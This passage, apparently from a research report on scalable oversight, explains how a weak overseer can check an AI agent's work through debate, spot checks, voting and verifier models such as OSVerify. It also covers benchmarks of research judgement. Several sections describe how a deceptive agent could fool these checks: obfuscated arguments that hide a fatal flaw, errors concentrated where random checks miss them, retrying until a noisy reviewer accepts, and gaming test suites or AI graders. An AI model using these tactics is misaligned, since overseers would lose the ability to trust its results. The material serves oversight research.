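Shu and colleagues' choice of cases also affects the scores. They kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given the solution and at least one weaker model failed without the solution. The benchmark's difficulty is therefore tuned to models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since surpassed. The comparison between certificates and conversations is more informative than the total scores.

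The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can recognize a false claim, but Shu and colleagues suggest a version that would. Since PSPACE contains the negation of every claim in it, the overseer can ask the agent to prove both "these graphs differ" and "these graphs are the same", in separate sessions. If the verifier accepts exactly one proof, the overseer learns the answer. If it accepts neither, the agent hasn't settled the question. For goals that a protocol covers, Claude Code's evaluator could likewise ask for a proof before it returns "impossible".

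## Goals whose check depends on human judgement

Interactive proofs let a weak overseer check enormous computations, but only if every step follows rules that a program could carry out. Suppose the courier company asks an agent to draft a contract of 1,000 clauses, each of which must be sound, meaning that it is enforceable and does what the company intended. No program defines "sound", so a lawyer has to read a clause and say yes or no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal contracts as an example because tiny errors in them can be very expensive, and cites a news report about a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

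In the theory, the lawyer is an oracle that answers yes or no in one step. The company could pay the lawyer to read all 1,000 clauses, but it wants to reach the same verdict with far fewer answers from the lawyer, using an agent it doesn't trust.

### Why one prover is not enough in general

The sum-check protocol doesn't work here, because the overseer would have to evaluate the computation at random points such as $x = 7$, where $x$ stands for a binary digit of a clause's number. A lawyer can assess only real clauses, whose binary digits are all 0 or 1, and there is no formula for the lawyer's judgement that the overseer could evaluate at other values.

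A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE, the theorem that one prover can convince an overseer of any true PSPACE claim, doesn't relativize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it is false for some oracles.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a more specific limit for an oracle with random answers (ROM stands for "random oracle model"). For any time limit $t$, there are problems that a program can solve in $t$ steps but that require an overseer to ask the oracle a number of questions that grows in proportion to $t$. A prover's help doesn't remove this requirement, even if the prover and overseer exchange many messages and the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

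For example, suppose one lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses of the contract and another would approve all but one, chosen at random. An overseer who asks about 100 clauses has a 90% chance of getting the same answers from both lawyers. A dishonest agent can also behave the same way in both cases, so talking to it doesn't help.

### Two agents who disagree

A second agent could help a human judge by pointing out flaws in the first agent's work, such as a bad clause in a document. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to compete by debating. Each agent states an answer to a question, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses.

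Call the agent that defends the contract the drafter and its opponent the critic. The debate might go like this:

1. The drafter claims that every clause is sound.
2. The critic objects that clause 612 lets the supplier cancel at 30 days' notice, although clause 12 promises a two-year term.
3. The drafter replies that clause 3 gives clause 12 priority.
4. The critic replies that clause 3 makes an exception for cancellations.

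The judge can settle this by reading clause 3, without considering the other 997 clauses.

Agents can also narrow a dispute about a whole contract down to a single clause. Suppose the drafter says that exactly 40 of 1,024 clauses shift risk to the company, and the critic says 41. The drafter gives a number for each half of the contract, such as 22 and 18. The judge checks that they add up to 40, and the critic picks the half whose number it disputes. After ten rounds of halving, one disputed clause is left, and the lawyer reads it. If the drafter's total is wrong, the number for at least one half must be wrong too, so the critic can always pick a half with a wrong number. If the total is right, the drafter can win by giving the correct numbers in every round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

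"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate can answer any question in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time, provided that both agents play perfectly. Every PSPACE question can be written as a game in which an agent arguing for "yes" and its opponent take turns making moves until the judge can test the outcome. The agent arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when that answer is correct.

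Without an oracle, a single prover covers the same class of questions as debate. But the proof for debate, unlike the one for a single prover, uses no polynomials, so it relativizes, meaning it still holds when an oracle is added, as Chen and colleagues note in *How to Avoid Debate*.

The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge reads. One agent writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, that takes 23 bits, 20 for the gate's number and 3 for the values. The paper shows that for an input of length $n$, a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough for everything that efficient debates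 can decide.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, so debate is useful only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder, though they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### How many answers the lawyer has to give

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, doesn't require the honest agent to have unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the basic protocol in three steps:

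1. The drafter writes out the whole check, with a prediction of the lawyer's answer wherever it needs one.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The overseer checks that step, asking the lawyer at most one question.

The lawyer needs to give only one answer, whether the contract has 1,000 clauses or a million. If the full check takes $T$ steps, the honest agent needs time of order $T \log T$, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But both agents have to predict the lawyer's answers accurately, because the lawyer never gives most of them. People settle disputes only during training. Afterwards, users accept the drafter's output unless the critic objects.

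Real lawyers don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the drafter predicts probabilities, for example that 75% of lawyers would approve a clause. If the critic disputes the figure, the overseer asks many lawyers and compares their approval rate with the prediction. The number of answers needed is proportional to $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the verdict is to the answers' probabilities. If no answer's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the verdict's probability changes by at most $K\delta$.

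For "every clause is sound", $K$ is very large. If each of the 1,000 clauses is certain to be approved, so is the contract. If each clause has a 99.9% chance of approval, the chance that all of them are approved is only about 37%. Lowering each clause's probability by 0.001 therefore lowers the contract's by about 0.63, so $K$ is at least 630 and $K^2$ is at least about 400,000. Having several lawyers read the whole contract would take less work.

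Even when $K$ is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of answers constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the task, but a constant can still be far too large to use. Their computer-checked version has different constants, and a tighter proof could probably reduce them a lot. In practice, the company could define "sound" as whatever a panel of lawyers decides by majority vote. If lawyers largely agree on a clause, the vote would almost always come out the same way, so the one-question protocol would usually work.

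### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the drafter to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, which is impossible for some claims. One such claim is that no combination of clauses lets the supplier avoid paying a penalty. A contract with 1,000 clauses has $2^{1000}$ combinations, far too many to list. The drafter could instead split the claim into two smaller ones, that no loophole uses clause 1 and that no loophole works without it. The critic would choose one of these, the drafter would split it again, and so on.

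In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that dishonest debaters could exploit this kind of splitting. They could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In the contract example, the critic might know that a loophole exists because another supplier has used it, but not know which clauses are involved. It can then only guess which part of the claim is false. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, the critic finds it in one debate out of 1,024 on average.

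Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if they could always tell which, they could factor the number.

A judge might notice that factoring is hard and distrust this particular argument, but the physics arguments contained no such warning sign. A debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

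The judge can't reject every argument in which the critic fails to find a flaw, because that would reject correct arguments too. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, one side says that it is very probably right, and the other says that it must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws.

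One possible remedy is to let the critic test the drafter on related sub-questions that the critic has constructed so that it already knows the answers. If the drafter can't answer those, the judge has a reason to doubt its other answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives examples where this works and others where it fails.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover splits a claim into parts, and the critic, called the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The critic no longer has to find the false part. The prover then picks a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and in the last round the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a human answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues,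 2026) gives the current version of the method, which was first published in 2025.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, nine of them true, and neither agent knows which part is false. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate is off by 0.01. The prover earns rewards in proportion to the estimator's errors, so it gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw it can't find itself.

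But the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing a little doubt about many parts. To prevent this, the protocol requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each part's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for a small number $\rho$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The claim becomes false if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are overturned. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

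If the claim is that every clause is sound, and the prover splits it into $q$ parts that must all be true, then $\rho = q$, because doubt about any part counts in full against the whole. The protocol saves a lot of work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, so it doesn't help here. With ten splits into two parts each, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only $1/2^{11}$, or 1/2,048.

If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator may need more computing power than the prover. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it for the July 2026 version.

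### Spot checks with a single agent

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate can realistically assume two agents with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of them truthful. They go back to a single prover. Barbara and colleagues had shown that a single prover can't work for every computation, so Chen and colleagues look for kinds of computation where it can.

One kind is *robust* computation. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The definition accounts for any effect the changed answers have on later questions.

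Suppose the courier company wants to know whether its drivers handled more than 90% of 100,000 complaints fairly. Only an expert can judge each case. If the true share is sure to be either above 95% or below 85%, changing 5% of the answers can't change the result, so the computation is 5%-robust. The protocol then works like this:

1. The agent carries out the whole computation, predicting the expert's answer to each of the 100,000 questions. It sends the overseer a short fingerprint of the list of questions and answers.
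2. The agent proves, with a succinct argument, that these answers lead to the claimed result. The expert isn't needed for this, because the list replaces the oracle.
3. The overseer picks $2/\varepsilon$ random positions in the list, here 40. The agent reveals those entries, and the overseer puts the same questions to the expert.
4. The overseer accepts only if the proof is valid and all 40 answers match.

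The fingerprint stops the agent from changing its list later. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, each check has at least a 5% chance of finding a wrong one, so the chance that all 40 checks miss is at most $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. If 5% or fewer are wrong, some errors may go undetected, but they can't change the result.

In general, the chance of missing is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is below $1/e^2$, or 13.5%. The number of checks depends only on $\varepsilon$, so a million complaints would also need 40 checks. Reducing the chance of missing to one in a thousand would take 135.

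For a simple percentage, the overseer could also sample complaints without the agent's help. The protocol is more useful when the answers feed into a long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe a review of research on caffeine and learning. The review relies on human judgement to identify studies with clear flaws, and a statistical model then combines the rest. The agent does all the computing, and the overseer checks a few of the judgements.

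This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give one that works against unlimited provers. That version needs more expert answers if later questions depend on earlier ones, and the overseer's computing time grows with the total number of questions.

Their other protocol needs only one question, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the protocol could check claims about a large collection of records. It doesn't help with the lawyer, for the same reason that sum-check doesn't.

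### One bad clause

The goal "Every clause is sound" is not at all robust, because changing one answer out of 1,000 can change the verdict. This means $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.1%, so the protocol would make more than 2,000 checks, which would take longer than reading the contract.

Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

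Redundancy makes honest mistakes less likely to produce a wrong verdict, but it does little against a dishonest agent. If five lawyers assess each clause, there are 5,000 answers, and changing three of them reverses the majority on one clause. This lowers the share of answers an agent has to falsify from 0.1% to 0.06%, so the protocol needs more than 3,300 checks. The definition of robustness allows an agent to put all its errors in one place, as a deceptive agent would.

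*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a historical example of this. According to Robert Caro's biography, Robert Moses, who never held elected office, gained enormous power in New York by drafting laws with a few key phrases that the legislators didn't understand. Checking a random sample of sentences from the laws would probably have missed those phrases.

Spot checks can still support a weaker claim about the contract. If 200 randomly chosen clauses are all sound, the company has good evidence that no more than about 1% are unsound. That may be enough if any errors would be minor and independent, but not if one clause could bankrupt the company. For that risk, a critic that searches for the worst clause is more useful than a random sample, if the critic is capable enough to find it. The company could use both, since the sample doesn't depend on the critic's ability or honesty.

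### People and models as verifiers

The theorems treat the expert's answers as correct by definition. In practice, people judging arguments make mistakes, and experiments on how much these protocols help them have had mixed results.

Irving and colleagues started with a program as the judge, which had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. This shows that competition can bring out useful evidence, but the pixels were always genuine, so the agents could mislead the judge only through their choice of pixels.

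*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares two experiments with human judges that reached different conclusions about whether debate helps people answer questions on short stories. In the experiment where debate helped, judges couldn't read the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when the debate ended. In the other, judges had limited time to read the story. Debate may therefore help most when the judge has little other access to the facts.

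Debate has also done better than *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for an answer and the judge questions that agent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports experiments in which human and model judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This is a reason for a lone overseer to choose what to check, as in a spot check, instead of letting the agent steer the conversation.

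Narrowing a dispute to one step may also make it harder to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A lawyer who sees only clause 612 might have the same difficulty.

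The same work also analyses a verifier who makes mistakes. Suppose a conference schedule violates one of its 50 requirements. A randomly chosen check finds the violation with probability 1/50, so finding it with 95% probability takes 149 checks. If the verifier wrongly fails a satisfied requirement 1% of the time, and one failure is enough to reject the schedule, a perfect schedule would pass all 149 checks only 22% of the time. Random checks are again a poor choice when a single error matters, because checking each requirement once would cover every possible violation and raise that pass rate to 61%.

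In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), language models serve as both prover and verifier. The prover defends its answer to a multiple-choice question with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

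On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier gave high-confidence answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of these were right. With GPT-5.4 as prover and its smaller version GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, 43% of the questions got high-confidence answers, and 97.6% of these were right. Roughly 78% of each pair's answers were right overall, so the GPT pair achieved its much higher accuracy by withholding more than half of its answers.

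The method failed with some weaker pairs on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge. For these pairs, accepted answers were at most slightly more accurate than rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. An overseer could check for this problem in advance by testing the pair on questions from the same field with known answers.

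## Checks that sometimes err

For most goals, nobody can supply a proof or a certificate, so the overseer has to rely on tests, sampling or a model reviewer. Each of these accepts some wrong results and rejects some right ones. The overseer therefore needs to know how likely an accepted result is to be right, which depends on both the agent and the check.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs for the courier company and 200 of them are correct. The company's test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts the 200 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted programs are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 were correct, the same suite would accept those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted programs would be correct.

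Let $p$ be the share of results that are right, $a$ the chance that the check accepts a right result, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. A result is right and accepted with probability $pa$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted results that are right is therefore

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is right by $a/f$. For the test suite this factor is 20, so odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 only become about 1 to 5.

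The table gives the share of accepted results that are right when the check accepts every right result.

| Share of results that are right | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

The harder the goal is for the agent, the better the check has to be. Showing that a check is good enough is also difficult. To be 95% confident that $f$ is below 0.1%, an overseer would have to run the check on about 3,000 results known to be wrong and see it reject all of them. Even then, the estimate holds only for wrong results like those tested.

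### Retrying until something passes

An agent with a test suite will often keep trying until a program passes. Suppose its attempts are independent and each is right with probability $p$. Retrying then makes it more likely that some program passes, but a program that passes after several rejections is only as likely to be right as one that passes on the first attempt.

With $p$ at 1% and $f$ at 5%, a single attempt usually fails the check, and about 5% of the time it ends in a false success. Within 50 attempts, there is a 95% chance that some program passes and a 79% chance that the agent stops on a wrong one.

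When tasks differ in difficulty, retrying makes the accepted results less reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of its attempts at half of its tasks and can never do the other half. With one attempt per task, 87% of the accepted results are right. If the agent retries each task until a result passes, the check eventually accepts a wrong result for every impossible task, and only 48% of the accepted results are right.

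An overseer should therefore ask how many attempts failed before one passed. In this example, a result that passes on the first attempt is right 87% of the time, but one that passes on the fifth is right only 38% of the time, because after four failures the task is probably one of the impossible ones.

A model reviewer's verdict may also vary from run to run. If an agent resubmits the same wrong result, with an independent 5% chance of acceptance each time, the result is more likely than not to be accepted within 14 tries. The overseer can prevent this by keeping the first verdict on each result.

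Wrong acceptances do more damage when the agent builds on earlier results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that a weak verifier ruins a large search for proofs, because false lemmas accumulate among the facts that later steps use. If each accepted lemma has an 83% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten lemmas in a proof are true is only about 16%. The paper recommends spending more computing power on verification as well as search.

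### Searching against the check

An agent that learns from a check's verdicts may change the check's false acceptance rate. If training rewards the agent for passing a test suite, it can get better at writing correct programs, incorrect programs that pass, or both.

Suppose training raises the share of right programs from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds that a program is right by four. If $f$, the share of wrong programs that the check accepts, also rises fourfold, from 5% to 20%, the two changes cancel, and 83% of accepted programs are right, as before. If $f$ rises to 50%, only 67% of accepted programs are right, even though the agent has become much more capable. If $f$ rises to 50% and the share of right programs stays at 20%, only 33% of accepted programs are right.

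The Lean bugs show that $f$ can depend heavily on who submits the results. Honest mistakes almost never trigger these bugs, but deliberate searches have found several.

A check can stay useful even when agents optimize against it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. The gains from the best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. If the agents had mainly exploited quirks of the original benchmarks, most of the gains should have disappeared in these tests.

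By contrast, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement.

An overseer can guard against an agent gaming its checks by keeping one check hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent has learned to game the test suite, so that only 33% of the accepted programs are right. A separate reviewer that accepts 90% of right programs and 20% of wrong ones would raise that share to 69%. But if the agent sees the reviewer's verdicts and tries again, it can learn to game the reviewer too.

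### Voting and its limits

Only experts can confirm some research results, such as long mathematical arguments in ordinary prose, and there are too few experts to read everything that models produce. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a model reviewer to select the solutions an expert should read. They aim to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small share of the right ones, such as 5%. They limit wrong rejections more strictly because these can lose a discovery, whereas a wrong acceptance wastes an expert's time.

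Accuracy would be a poor target here. If 1% of the solutions are right, a reviewer that rejects everything is 99% accurate.

A common method is *voting*. A model judges the whole solution several times, and the system rejects the solution if enough verdicts are negative. Requiring fewer negative verdicts catches more wrong solutions but also rejects more right ones.

Adding more votes soon stops improving the results. Nie and colleagues tested voting with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, a set of solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. They capped false rejections at 5%. The method rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. On a set of research problems, it rejected 35.6% with either number of votes.

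More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't change that rate. If the model rejects one wrong proof 30% of the time and a correct one 40% of the time, no threshold can reliably reject the first and keep the second. Additional votes repeat the model's consistent errors, just as repeated runs of a test suite miss the same bugs.

Rejecting a solution after a single negative vote doesn't work either. If each vote has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, the proof passes all 16 independent votes only 44% of the time.

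### Finding an error, then confirming it

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, divides the work between two components:

1. The *proposer* reads the whole solution and lists possible errors. It then splits the solution in two, splits each half again, and looks for errors in each piece with the full solution still in view. This gives up to seven passes.
2. The *validator* examines each proposed error separately. It classifies the error as not real, as minor, or as substantial enough to make the solution invalid. It does this 16 times for each error.
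3. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" verdicts that any one error received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

The proposer can raise many false alarms because the validator filters them out. The design relies on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. On the research problems, gpt-oss-120b distinguished real errors from false alarms and minor slips with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for distinguishing wrong solutions from right ones. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first leaves out errors the proposer missed, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, judged which proposed errors were real.

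Nie and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version of the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected using gpt-oss-120b when false rejections were at most 5%. Hard2Verify consists of model-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval is the set of research problems.

| Benchmark | Wrong solutions | Right solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
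|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also did better than voting with another model, GPT-5 mini, on all three sets. Extra computing power doesn't explain the advantage. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and the trained version 94.8%.

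The thresholds behind the table are somewhat favourable, because Nie and colleagues chose them on the same solutions they used for the test. But OSVerify's advantage remained when they chose thresholds using 100 other right solutions. With a target of 5% false rejections, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong Putnam100 solutions and 2 of the 50 right ones. Voting rejected none, because at least two of the 100 right solutions had received negative votes on all 16 votes, which left no score high enough for a rejection.

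The Putnam100 results may also reflect differences in writing style. All of its correct solutions come from the competition's official archive, while models wrote all of the wrong ones. A validator could learn to recognize the style instead of the errors, and most of the training examples came from Putnam problems. This might partly explain why training helped so much more on Putnam100 than elsewhere.

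Hard2Verify avoids this problem because models wrote both its right and its wrong solutions. OSVerify still beat voting there by about 15 points, which is good evidence that the method works. Training the validator did not improve the result. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer found, and a validator can't confirm errors the proposer missed.

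### How much expert time this saves

The average number of solutions an expert has to read for each right one that the filter keeps is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)f}{pa},$$

which is 1 divided by the share of accepted results that are right. Suppose 1% of the solutions are right and the filter keeps 95% of those. Without a filter, the expert reads 100 solutions for each right one. At the rejection rates for Putnam100, voting reduces this to about 65, OSVerify to about 32, and OSVerify with the trained validator to about 12.

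This saves a lot of work, but about 97% of the solutions that OSVerify accepts would still be wrong, so it can't replace the expert, and an agent can't treat acceptance as proof of success.

The amount of reading saved also depends on how rare correct solutions are. If half of the solutions are correct, the expert reads 1.6 solutions for each correct one after voting and 1.3 after OSVerify, a difference that hardly justifies a complicated filter.

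### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models in these tests to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve. For real research papers, they switched to frontier models. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its field. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real and that the main conclusions remain valid after revision.

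OSVerify should reject all 11 papers if the goal is a proof that is correct as written. If the goal is to find out whether the theorem is true, those would be 11 false rejections. The validator therefore has to distinguish minor errors from substantial ones according to the overseer's goal.

The result shows that OSVerify can find errors that OpenAI's own models missed. But Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised on these papers, so we can't tell how much time an expert would spend on mistaken objections.

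A different kind of check can find an error that many repetitions of the same check miss. OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify to check the work of an agent that was trying to prove open conjectures. OSVerify accepted the agent's proofs of three statements about relative Langlands duality, and experts confirmed them. These are selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate a false acceptance rate.

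### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they picked the one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

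To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They estimated human accuracy by comparing these answers with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

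Guessing would give 50%, and chance could explain every model's score except Fable 5's. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, at least one would have reached about 60% more than a third of the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. This suggests that its result wasn't only luck.

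Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs whose proposals responded to the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

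The human figure applies only to pairs that one researcher considered clear-cut. In the first round of scoring, before discussion and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. On typical pairs of proposals, a single expert's opinion may therefore be almost as poor a check as a model's.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had roughly ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The criticism is fair, because the test measures quick judgements, and either group might do better with more time and reference material.

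### Why proofs may be easier to judge

We can compare OSVerify and TASTE by how much a favourable verdict changes the odds. If Fable 5 chooses a proposal from a TASTE pair, the odds that the researcher preferred it are multiplied by 60/40, or 1.5. If a human chooses it, they are multiplied by about 3.3. On Putnam100, the odds that a proof is right are multiplied by 95/61.6, or about 1.5, if voting accepts it, and by about 3.2 if OSVerify accepts it.

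So gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model than Fable 5, provided as much evidence about proofs as Fable 5 did about proposals, and roughly twice as much when it checked specific errors. This comparison is rough, because the pairs and the proofs may not have been equally hard to tell apart, but it suggests that something about proofs makes them easier to judge.

One likely reason is that a single substantial error invalidates a proof, and people can check that error separately from the rest. For example, one problem in Hard2Verify concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One solution included the claim that every cut must run all the way across, and expert annotators had marked the solution as valid. Nie and colleagues refuted the claim with a counterexample that readers can check for themselves: a wide rectangle above two squares placed side by side,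 where the cut between the squares stops at the wide rectangle. They changed the label to "invalid".

A disagreement about two research proposals is much harder to settle this way. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading does not resolve either kind. An experiment might settle the first, but the second may have no correct answer.

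Models do well at some kinds of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently they design experiments and learn from the outcomes on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing budget as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But in TasteVal the model sees the result of each experiment before it plans the next and gets a numerical score at the end, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a proposal that nobody has carried out.

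Two other studies, using different measures, suggest that models have more trouble choosing what to study than working out how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test rewards proposals for resembling published work, so it would penalize a good idea that nobody else had.

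An overseer could still use OSVerify's method for part of judging proposals. About a third of the disagreements in TASTE arose because someone had misread a proposal, found its text confusing or didn't know about earlier work. A proposer could point out these specific problems, and a validator could confirm them. The remaining disagreements would be about forecasts and priorities.

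## Benchmarks in which success is expensive to check

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Its makers have to decide whether each agent met the goal of each task. If an expert needs a day to check one result, checking 12 agents on 100 tasks takes 1,200 working days. To reduce this work, benchmark makers run tests that stand in for the goal, compare the result with a professional's, choose problems whose solutions are easy to recognize, or let experts judge the results later.

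### Tests that stand in for the goal

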